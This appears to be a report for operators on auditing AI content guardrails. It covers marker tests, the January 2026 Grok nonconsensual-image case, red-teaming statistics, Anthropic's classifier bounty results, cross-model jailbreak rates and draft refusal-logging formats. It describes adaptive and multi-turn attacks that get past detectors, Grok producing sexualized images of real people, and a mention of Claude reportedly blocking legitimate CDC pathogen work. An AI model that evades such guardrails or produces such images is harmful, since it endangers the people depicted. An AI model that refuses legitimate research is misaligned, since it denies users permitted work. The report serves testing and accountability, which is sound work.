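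Barking Iguana's blog post *Making a Bedrock App Audit-Ready* explains that AWS's CloudTrail service records who changed a guardrail and when, while AWS Config can keep the settings from before and after the change. The operator can set alerts for edits as well as deletions. It can also withhold the right to edit guardrails from the people and programs that run the application, so that one stolen key doesn't give an intruder control of both the application and its guardrails.

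### A routine check

A routine check starts with a list of every route. The operator should build it from the model provider's bills, the list of issued keys and the network records rather than from the guardrail's log, because a route with no guardrail has no entries in that log.

The operator then sends marker requests, which are harmless messages that the approved configuration must block. Flowable suggests "You are an idiot", which OpenAI's moderation service flags as harassment. An invented word on a blocklist also works, and since a model has no reason to refuse it, nobody will mistake a trained refusal for a block. But that word tests only the blocklist, so the operator needs another marker for the classifier. On Azure, a marker that the default filter allows but the customer's stricter filter blocks would show whether somebody assigned the stricter filter.

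Output checks need a different kind of marker, because the input check blocks any prompt that contains the invented word, and the output check then never runs. The tester can instead ask the model to join two harmless halves of the word, so that the whole word first appears in the answer. The tester should send the markers through every route, with streaming on and off, and in every language and file type the service accepts.

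Markers find complete failures quickly but can easily miss partial ones. If one server in 20 has an outdated configuration and requests reach the servers at random, the operator needs 59 markers for a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the check fails to run on one request in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 markers. To find failures this rare, the operator needs a record of every request.

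Finally, the operator compares the live configuration with the approved one, including the guardrail's version, its thresholds, the action for each category, the streaming mode and the behaviour on error. Some of these settings may be in the application's code, so the comparison must cover the code too. AWS Config can run rules continuously to show whether a setting stayed in place between inspections.

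### The Grok image restrictions of January 2026

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit posted images with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the standalone Grok app still generated images for users without a subscription.

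X announced further restrictions on 14 January. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. X also said it had blocked all users from generating such images through the Grok account and "Grok in X" in places where this is illegal. It did not list the standalone app among the restricted routes. Two days later, the Guardian reported that its journalists had turned photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and had posted the results on X. Diciu, covering the finding for the broadcaster LBC, wrote that the content came from the standalone app.

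Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) then describes a larger test by nine reporters. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the report, states that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts from 14 to 16 January and 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all identical or nearly identical prompts. Grok's public account on X, however, produced fewer such images than before.

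Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts this could be chance. X and xAI did not respond when the reporters asked whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly answered questions about the images with "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters often couldn't tell why a request had failed. Of the 24 prompts that did not produce the requested image, only seven produced a message that the request was inappropriate. The others led to no reply, a generic error or pictures of different people.

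The tests don't show whether a check was missing, ran without acting on its verdict, or ran and missed the content. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) suggests that the new measures stopped obvious requests but not creatively worded ones. If so, the creatively worded requests evaded the check. The standalone app may have had no such check at first.

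Lawyers for xAI and X later made a broader claim in a letter of 6 March 2026 to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse. They "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent, and wrote that safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January to the Grok account, Grok in X and the chatbot at Grok.com. Reuters ran its second round of tests a week after 20 January. The results contradict the letter if the reporters used one of those three routes, but Reuters reported only that they used the Grok chatbot.

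On 9 March, three days after the letter, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. An operator needs this information to find the original requests in its records and repeat them by the same route. The company later reran the prompts and reported that Grok in X refused them.

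The Amsterdam District Court found this insufficient. The judge noted that the measures apparently did not cover the standalone app, and that the company had argued that complete compliance was technically impossible. The company had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because such testing is prohibited, so it had little basis for claiming that such images could not be generated. On 26 March the court banned xAI from generating or distributing nonconsensual sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. In these interim proceedings, the judge found reasonable doubt about the safeguards but did not determine how they had failed.

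Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, reported in October 2026 that it had gathered evidence on X but had not yet decided whether the company had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. According to Ofcom, the company restricted that service in January after the regulator contacted it, and Ofcom is still monitoring the restrictions.

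## Testing whether a guardrail holds against people trying to defeat it

Marker requests show whether a guardrail runs and acts, but they aren't disguised, so they don't show how well it resists evasion. To learn that, the operator needs people and programs that try hard to defeat the guardrail. This is called red-teaming. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that obtained prohibited content. The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so the same guardrail can stop nearly every attempt in one test and almost none in another.

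### Setting the terms of the test

Before the first attempt, the operator should decide and write down the configuration, the prohibited outcome, the attacker's access, the time and number of attempts allowed, and the grader. If any of these changes partway through, the attempts before and after the change belong to different tests.

Testers should use the configuration that customers get, with the same guardrail version, thresholds, streaming mode and error behaviour, because a single setting can make a large difference. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in multi-turn conversations. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43.47% of the time with it on. Testers should also attack the whole service, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software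 could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

A test has to define the prohibited outcome specifically enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, language models wrote a rubric, a list of the points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. One reason to measure detail is that evading a guardrail can make the answer worse. When the researchers applied two evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The chat service's operator should still count weak answers, because a poor answer that version 3 prohibits is a bypass.

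*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything inside the model, attackers who see its outputs with their numerical scores, and attackers who see only the finished text. A customer of the chat service is in the last group. Nasr and colleagues still recommend telling human testers how the defences work, because real attackers may find out. Their program got past one defence, which relied on a hidden prompt, 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when they simulated an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

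The operator also has to limit the testers' time and define what counts as one try, which could be one prompt, one conversation or a week's work on one target. Conley and Chang calculate their success rate for multi-turn tests per attack, and their conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Unpaid testers may give up early. Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 in the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

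### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

The operator runs three tests. The first uses a fixed set of prompts, the second uses people who change their approach each time the guardrail blocks them, and the third uses a program that does the same.

The fixed set of prompts is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for comparing two versions of a guardrail or noticing that an update has made one worse. But a good score on it is weak evidence that the guardrail will hold against adaptive attackers. The prompts predate the guardrail and usually targeted other systems. Many are also public, so the developer may have trained the guardrail on them or on similar ones.

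Even if its prompts are secret, a fixed test set measures only the guardrail's average performance on prompts the attacker didn't choose, while an attacker needs just one approach that works. Suppose there are 100 kinds of disguise, and the guardrail always recognizes 99 of them and never recognizes the other. On a fixed set with equal numbers of each kind, the attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries each kind in turn will find the one that works within 100 attempts and can then succeed every time by reusing it.

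Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In their automated tests, a program proposed prompts, scored the results, kept the most promising prompts and revised them. One defence, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the program raised it to 96%.

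Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, so they most resemble the guardrails discussed here. The program got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. After each attempt it received the detector's confidence score, which most services would hide from customers. These tests used prompt injection, not requests for harmful content. Nasr and colleagues tested only two defences against harmful requests, an added instruction and a retrained model, and the program defeated them 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. The results therefore give strong reason to worry about content classifiers, although none was tested directly.

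*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for some of the same defences. On a small model protected by PIGuard or either of two other defences, fixed attacks had low success rates, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached between 71% and 96% against those three defences. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but they illustrate why an adaptive success rate is only a minimum, since a better attacker, or the same one with more time, may succeed more often. To limit costs, the 2026 paper also ran its adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable.

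Human testers remain necessary because they find weaknesses that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers' program succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the participants together succeeded in all of them, though 500 people can try many more ideas than one program. A program is still valuable because the operator can rerun it after every update, and few operators could afford to do that with hundreds of people.

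### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose the chat service's testers make $n$ independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of success, and none succeeds. The chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, about 2.996, rounded up. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but if it were above 1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 300 times.

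A rate of 1% per try is not reassuring if attackers can keep trying. By the formula for repeated attempts, someone with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So a clean test of 300 attempts can't rule out a 63% chance of success for an attacker who makes 100. To rule out anything above 5% for an attacker with $k$ tries, at the same level of confidence, the operator needs

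$$n = k \cdot \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58k$$

If an attacker has 100 tries, that means about 5,800 clean attempts. An automated test can easily run that many, but a small human team probably can't.

These calculations fail against an adaptive attacker, because the attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. If 300 prompts are rewordings of one idea, they provide much less information than 300 different ideas. The bound also applies only to attempts of the kind the testers made. For example, in *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that authorize payments, one category of attack caused an unpermitted transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-message attempts. With one success instead of none, the 95% upper bound is about $4.74/n$, or 0.22%. When the attack extended over several turns, 112 of 2,183 attempts succeeded (5.1%), more than 20 times the bound.

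In the reconnaissance category, the same benchmark recorded no successes in 812 single-message attempts or 789 multi-turn attempts, which gives upper bounds of 0.37% and 0.38% on the success rates. These bounds apply only to that category.

The operator can partly deal with the problem by counting testers instead of prompts. If ten skilled testers each work for 40 hours and none succeeds, the calculation with $n = 10$ gives an upper bound of 26%, so up to about a quarter of similar testers might still succeed within 40 hours. This bound is much weaker than one based on the thousands of prompts they sent, but it is better justified because each tester's prompts build on one another. It requires the testers to work separately, and it applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and time.

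Once somebody finds a prompt that works, the earlier rate no longer matters, because they can reuse or publish the prompt, and it may work close to 100% of the time until the operator fixes the gap. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute evaluated 22 anonymized models with 1.8 million attempts in total and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model proved vulnerable, even though the average was only about one harmful behaviour for every 29 attempts.

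### Errors by the grader

Someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. With hundreds of thousands of attempts, the grader is normally another language model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Let $s$ be the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and $f$ the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The recorded success rate is then

$$r = ps + (1-p)f$$

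If the grader misses some successful bypasses, recording none is weaker evidence that the guardrail holds. Assuming the grader recognizes a fraction $s$ of successes and produces no false positives, the upper bound on the success rate after $n$ attempts with no recorded success is about $3/(ns)$. For 300 attempts, this is 1.25% if the grader recognizes 80% of successes, and 2% if it recognizes half.

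False positives have the opposite effect, and when the success rate is low they can easily outnumber the real successes. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. A grader that recognizes 80% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures will record about 108 successes, only 8 of them real. People can read 108 answers in a day and remove the false positives, but they are unlikely to find the two missed successes among almost 9,900 recorded failures. A more practical way to estimate $s$ is to give the grader known prohibited answers, for example from a model without safeguards, and count how many it recognizes. These should include disguised answers, since a disguise that gets past the guardrail may also get past the grader.

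Automated attacks are harder to grade because a program that learns from the grader's scores may find text that the grader counts as a successful attack but a person would not. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are unreliable for this reason, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

A test can also miss successful attacks if it counts late flags on streamed answers as defences. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag at any point as a successful defence when they compared classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

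### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of a content guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The system increased computation by 23%.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported tests of their own version of this system and three successors. Participants in a bounty programme received the eight weapons questions and tried to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A method that worked for more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

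| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
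| Final system: two stages, using the model's internal signals | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They had found four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation, which took an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates.

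The size of the compute saving depends on the comparison. The paper's headline figure of 40 times compares the final system with the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29 times. The reduction in refusals is also smaller on a like-for-like basis, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system refused 0.073% of production traffic, while the original refused 0.38%.

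The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the last generation, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Under a Poisson model, which treats the discoveries as independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If the final system were no better than the two-stage system, the expected number would be about 1.7, and finding one or none would be unsurprising.

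The tests also differed in which Claude models the classifiers protected. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. Some of these changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the raw comparison may underestimate the later systems.

The result of a test also depends on who does the testing. The 569,000 queries in Anthropic's bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

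These figures also don't count bypasses as this report defines them. The tests did not count a method that obtained detailed answers to five questions as a high-risk vulnerability, or an answer with less than half the detail of an unprotected one as a success. Under a policy like version 3, the answers in either case could contain prohibited content. The tests also covered only weapons questions, so they don't measure how well the same classifiers would stop other content, such as harassment or fraud.

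### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

If skilled attackers eventually defeat every system, the time they need may be more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

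The institute's testers combine human judgement with automation. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes four experts who questioned a chatbot about a biological weapon. When it declined to answer, they used their own program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave detailed instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

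Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for someone acting alone, but a minor one for a criminal group or a government. The figures come from unusually skilled people with specialized tools, so a novice would probably take longer or give up, unless they got a finished method from someone else. Operators who measure a guardrail by the effort needed to defeat it should therefore ask how soon they could detect and close a gap after someone found it.

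The 40-fold increase also applies to only one subject in two models. The institute notes that safeguards vary in strength between models, and that the increase in effort applies only to certain kinds of request. Developers tend to protect the most dangerous subjects most strongly, so a customer can't infer from a figure on biological weapons that a guardrail against abusive language has improved.

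Independent testers can produce figures for the newest models only if they have access to them. In October 2026 the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and their safeguards. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports that, according to a letter the institute published in September, Anthropic had said that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

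### Comparisons between products

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* uses the same test to compare the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, completed the tests before 10 March 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. It used the same language model on all three platforms, turned on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. It sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research.

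| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked by input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, but it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts it blocked were mathematics questions. Platform 2 looks clearly better on this set of prompts, though the ranking might differ for a customer who chose less strict settings.

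The three output filters blocked two, one and none of the answers to the jailbreak prompts, respectively. The model itself refused many of the requests, which left the filters nothing to block, so not every unblocked answer was a miss. To measure an output filter's recall, testers need prohibited answers, so they should switch off the model's refusals or supply the answers themselves.

All of Unit 42's jailbreak prompts were single messages from a fixed set. In May 2026, Conley and Chang compared single messages with longer conversations. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models that companies offer only as a service, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest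 multi-turn rate, 7.89%.

A buyer who looked only at the single-prompt results would have ranked these models in a different order, but the figures don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. For all three Amazon models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts, by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. An attacker with several turns can always send the single prompt first, so extra turns alone can't make the best attack weaker. The two tests must have differed in what they asked for or how they asked.

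*APort Vault* gives another reason to break down a multi-turn average by attack category. Across the six categories it compares, unpermitted transfers were about 14 times as frequent in multi-turn attempts as in single-message ones. Without one category, in which successes rose from 1 to 112, the ratio is about two. An operator who knew only the overall ratio might rebuild its whole handling of conversations when one specific fix would have removed most of the problem.

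Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters or system instructions that a finished product would have. Their rates therefore indicate how much a guardrail would have to catch, but don't measure how much it catches. They chose some prompts that were likely to succeed, and they took the grades from an earlier process whose reliability they didn't examine. With roughly 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a difference of one or two percentage points between models could be due to chance.

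In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on further tests by Cisco. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, researchers obtained potentially dangerous information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Digital Trends doesn't say how many conversations there were or how the answers were judged, so its account shows that evasion was possible but not how often it works.

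Constantin (2026) put a success rate of 88% in the headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. This appears to be the May figure for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. That model was not among the three chatbots, and the rate covers attacks involving many subjects, not just biological weapons.

Guardrails can also block legitimate work. Digital Trends mentions that Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A test of a biology guardrail should include legitimate requests from such users. General chat traffic contains few of these requests, so a low overall refusal rate can hide the problem.

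### Results that developers publish themselves

Developers usually publish their own safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Before relying on a figure, a reader should check whether the test covered the model alone or the complete service. For example, the 91.5% refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra covers only the model's trained refusals. It doesn't show how many of the requests Astra didn't refuse would have been stopped by OpenAI's classifiers, or how Astra would respond to an attacker who kept changing approach.

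Some tests leave out the safeguards to find out what the model can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company network that the AI Security Institute had spent five months building. None of the usual safeguards were active, so the result suggests how much an attacker could gain by bypassing a guardrail, but it is not evidence that anyone bypassed one.

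## What to record for each request

To show what the guardrail did with the 1,000,000 requests the chat service handled in the month, the operator needs a guardrail record for each one, including those it allowed. A red-team test can't show this, because it only estimates how well the guardrail would resist attack. If the service logs only blocks, neither an answer that passed the check nor one that never went through it leaves a record, so the operator can't tell them apart.

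### The fields of a guardrail record

The table shows a record of the output check on one answer, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Question it helps answer | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | r-418233 | Which entries concern the same request? | The link between a verdict and the answer it covers |
| Time of receipt | 12 June, 14:02:07.310 | Did the request arrive before or after a change in settings? | The order of events |
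| Model version | chat-5.2 | Which model wrote the answer? | The ability to repeat the request on the same model |
| Policy version | 3 | What did the operator prohibit at the time? | The standard for judging the answer |
| Guardrail version | out-7 | Which check judged the answer? | The link between test results and live traffic |
| Threshold | 0.80 | What score would have caused a flag? | Evidence that somebody weakened the setting |
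| Score | 0.62 | How close did the answer come to a flag? | Near misses |
| Verdict | Allow | What did the guardrail conclude? | Evidence that the check finished |
| Action taken | Delivered in full | What did the service do with the verdict? | The difference between blocking and detect-only mode |
| Hash of delivered text | 9f2c… | Is this the text the user received? | A way to test a user's copy of the answer |
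| Errors | None | Did anything crash, time out or fall back? | The reason for a missing verdict |

Version 3 requires two checks, so each request needs more than one log entry. The service can write one entry at receipt, one for each check and one at delivery, all with the same request identifier. It should also record the account and conversation identifiers, which reviewers need to find split tasks. Each check's entry should include a hash of the text the check received and the time of its verdict, which can reveal asynchronous streaming.

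The component that sends the answer should write the action field. A guardrail can record that it returned "block", but not what the gateway did next. In detect-only mode, for example, the gateway delivers the answer anyway.

The threshold and the score are most useful together. An "allow" verdict on a score of 0.62 is correct if the threshold is 0.80 but a malfunction if it is 0.50. Stored scores also let the operator count how many answers a stricter threshold would have flagged, without rerunning the classifier. The log needs enough decimal places to show which side of the threshold a score fell on. If it rounds 0.7996 to 0.80, a correct "allow" at a threshold of 0.80 looks like an error. Some checking services return only true or false, in which case the operator should leave the score empty.

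Version records matter most when somebody investigates an answer long after it was given. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who approved them. In many organizations, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, software-release logs and email threads.

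The chat service can avoid that by giving each approved configuration an identifier and writing it in every entry. A separate change log then holds the full settings, the date and the approver's name. The identifier has to come from the configuration the guardrail loaded. If the software copies it from the approved file, every entry will show the approved version even after the live settings have changed. If a cloud provider can update the model behind a guardrail without changing the version number, as AWS does, the operator should also record any model version the provider returns.

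### Why the service should record receipt first

If the gateway writes an entry as soon as each request arrives, the log will show which requests never got a guardrail verdict. The simplest design, in which only the guardrail writes an entry once it has a verdict, records nothing if the guardrail crashes, times out or isn't attached to the route. During the one-hour outage described earlier, about 1,389 answers would go out. The guardrail's log would look as if nobody had used the service for that hour, while the gateway's log would contain about 1,389 entries without a verdict.

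Recording each request's receipt before its verdict also makes selective logging easier to detect. An operator that logs requests only after the verdict can leave out those that would look bad, and nobody reading the log would notice a gap. If the receipt is already in the log, the operator has to explain why no result followed.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, supports this approach. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a required check that never ran. A log can contain such an event only if an earlier entry recorded that the change was expected.

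The gateway has to save the receipt entry before it forwards the request, or a crash could erase both the entry and the request. This adds a short delay and makes the service depend on its log. If the log is unavailable, the service must either refuse requests or answer them without a record. It has to refuse them if the records are meant to support a claim about every request. If the log, the model and the two checks are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, about 4,000 of the million requests would fail, compared with 3,000 without the log.

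### A draft format for refusal records

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format built on this order of entries. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet. SCITT is an existing IETF architecture in which a party signs statements and registers them with an outside log, called a transparency service. Revision 04, dated 24 October 2026, defines four types of entry. Every entry has its own identifier, a timestamp and the name of the system that wrote it.

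| Entry | Meaning | Other required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | The service received a request | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Session, hashed user identity, model, policy, hashes of images or audio |
| DENY | The service refused it | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category, score, reason, whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | The service generated content | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
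| ERROR | The system failed | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code, message |

The service must create the ATTEMPT before any safety evaluation begins. Every registered ATTEMPT must then have exactly one outcome, which the draft calls the completeness invariant:

$$|\text{ATTEMPT}| = |\text{DENY}| + |\text{GENERATE}| + |\text{ERROR}|$$

Suppose the chat service's log for the month contains 1,000,000 ATTEMPT entries, 4,000 DENY entries, 995,900 GENERATE entries and 60 ERROR entries. The difference is

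$$1{,}000{,}000 - (4{,}000 + 995{,}900 + 60) = 40$$

If every outcome belongs to one of these attempts and no attempt has more than one, 40 attempts have no outcome. The totals alone can't establish that these conditions hold. If retries wrote a second outcome for five attempts, 45 attempts would have no outcome, but the difference between the totals would still be 40. The auditor therefore has to match entries by identifier. According to Kamimura, two outcomes for one attempt indicate a data integrity failure, and an outcome without an attempt indicates a fabricated entry or a logging failure.

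Some of the 40 requests may have been in progress when the month ended. The service receives about 0.39 requests per second, so if an answer takes 20 seconds, about eight requests are in progress at any moment. For all 40 to be in progress, the average answer would have to take more than 100 seconds. The times of receipt can help identify requests that were still in progress, which should have arrived shortly before midnight on the last day and received an outcome soon afterwards. Human review can take longer, so the draft recommends that operators document how long an outcome may take.

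Attempts that stay open past that limit are gaps in the evidence, because the users may have received unchecked answers or nothing at all. The operator can't include these requests in a claim that no guardrail was bypassed unless another record shows what happened.

The 60 errors also need investigation, because an ERROR entry does not show that the service enforced its policy. A high error rate can come from ordinary faults or from hostile inputs. The format could also hide some errors. If a long prompt crashes the classifier and the service fails open, the user gets an answer and the attempt would naturally be logged as GENERATE. Each attempt has only one outcome, so the crash won't appear among the errors. The operator needs a separate error field in the GENERATE entry to record it.

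### A balanced count does not show that the checks ran

Matching every attempt to an outcome would not prove that the guardrail ran, because a GENERATE entry has no standard field for a verdict, a score or a guardrail version. If somebody had switched off the output classifier for the whole month, each answer would still have an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE entry, and the totals would still match.

The draft permits extra fields, so the chat service can add the missing ones and also count its verdicts. Suppose 2,500 of the 4,000 denials came from the input check and 1,500 from the output check. The output check should have run on at least 995,900 + 1,500 = 997,400 answers. If the log has only 997,300 output verdicts, at least 100 are missing, and the operator has to find out whether the check failed to run or ran without writing its entry.

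Some ordinary cases don't fit the four types. When the model itself declines a request, its refusal is also generated text that the output check should have judged. The operator could record it as a GENERATE entry with a note that the model refused, which keeps the count of output verdicts correct. A streamed answer that the guardrail stops halfway is harder to classify. DENY suggests that the user received nothing, so the entry should also state how much text was sent and include that text's hash. The operator should write down its rule for such cases before the month begins, because reclassifying them changes the reported number of refusals.

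Kamimura acknowledges that only evidence from outside the log can reveal a request that the service never logged. If someone deletes an ATTEMPT together with its outcome, the remaining attempts and outcomes still match. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs an earlier commitment to the full set of entries, such as the transparency service's log. Revision 04 also drops the earlier claim that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging, and more accurately describes selective logging as detectable among registered attempts.

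The format has also seen little practical use. The only known implementation is from Kamimura's own organization, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which has published a proof of concept but has not assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of such records as evidence. The document is an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard, and it expires on 27 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it. An operator can still use its most useful ideas, the early receipt entry and the matching of outcomes, without adopting the format.

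### Storing text or storing hashes

The draft requires a hash of each prompt and prohibits storing the prompt itself, so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material. This also protects users, whose prompts may include medical or family details. But reviewers cannot tell from a hash what the user asked, so they could not use the record to find prohibited answers that the output classifier missed.

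Kamimura cites the Grok images of January 2026 as a reason for keeping verifiable refusal records. Such records could have shown how many requests Grok refused, but not whether the images it generated were sexualized, because a GENERATE entry holds at most a hash of the image.

Hashes can still settle some disputes. If a user complains about an answer and supplies the text, the operator can hash it and look for a match in the log. A match shows that the log has an entry for that text. A failed match proves less, because the hash changes if the user alters even a space or a social network compresses a posted image.

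Hashes also don't guarantee privacy. Someone with access to the log can hash likely prompts and compare the results with the logged hashes, which Kamimura calls a dictionary attack. Suppose a prompt consists of a standard sentence and an eight-digit customer number. There are 100 million possible versions, and a computer that tries ten million hashes per second can test them all in ten seconds. The draft suggests access controls, rate limits and limited retention, but rate limits don't help once somebody has copied the log. A keyed hash protects privacy better because nobody can compute it without a secret key, but an auditor then needs the key or the operator's help to check a text.

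*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft also submitted to the IETF, takes the opposite approach. It defines a signed record that contains the full messages, the tools an AI agent used, the results those tools returned and, where available, the model's reasoning. A reviewer could use this record to reassess an old answer, and the tool results could preserve the web page behind a prompt injection. But the record may contain personal data and confidential information, so Birkholz and colleagues call for access controls and a log of who has read it.

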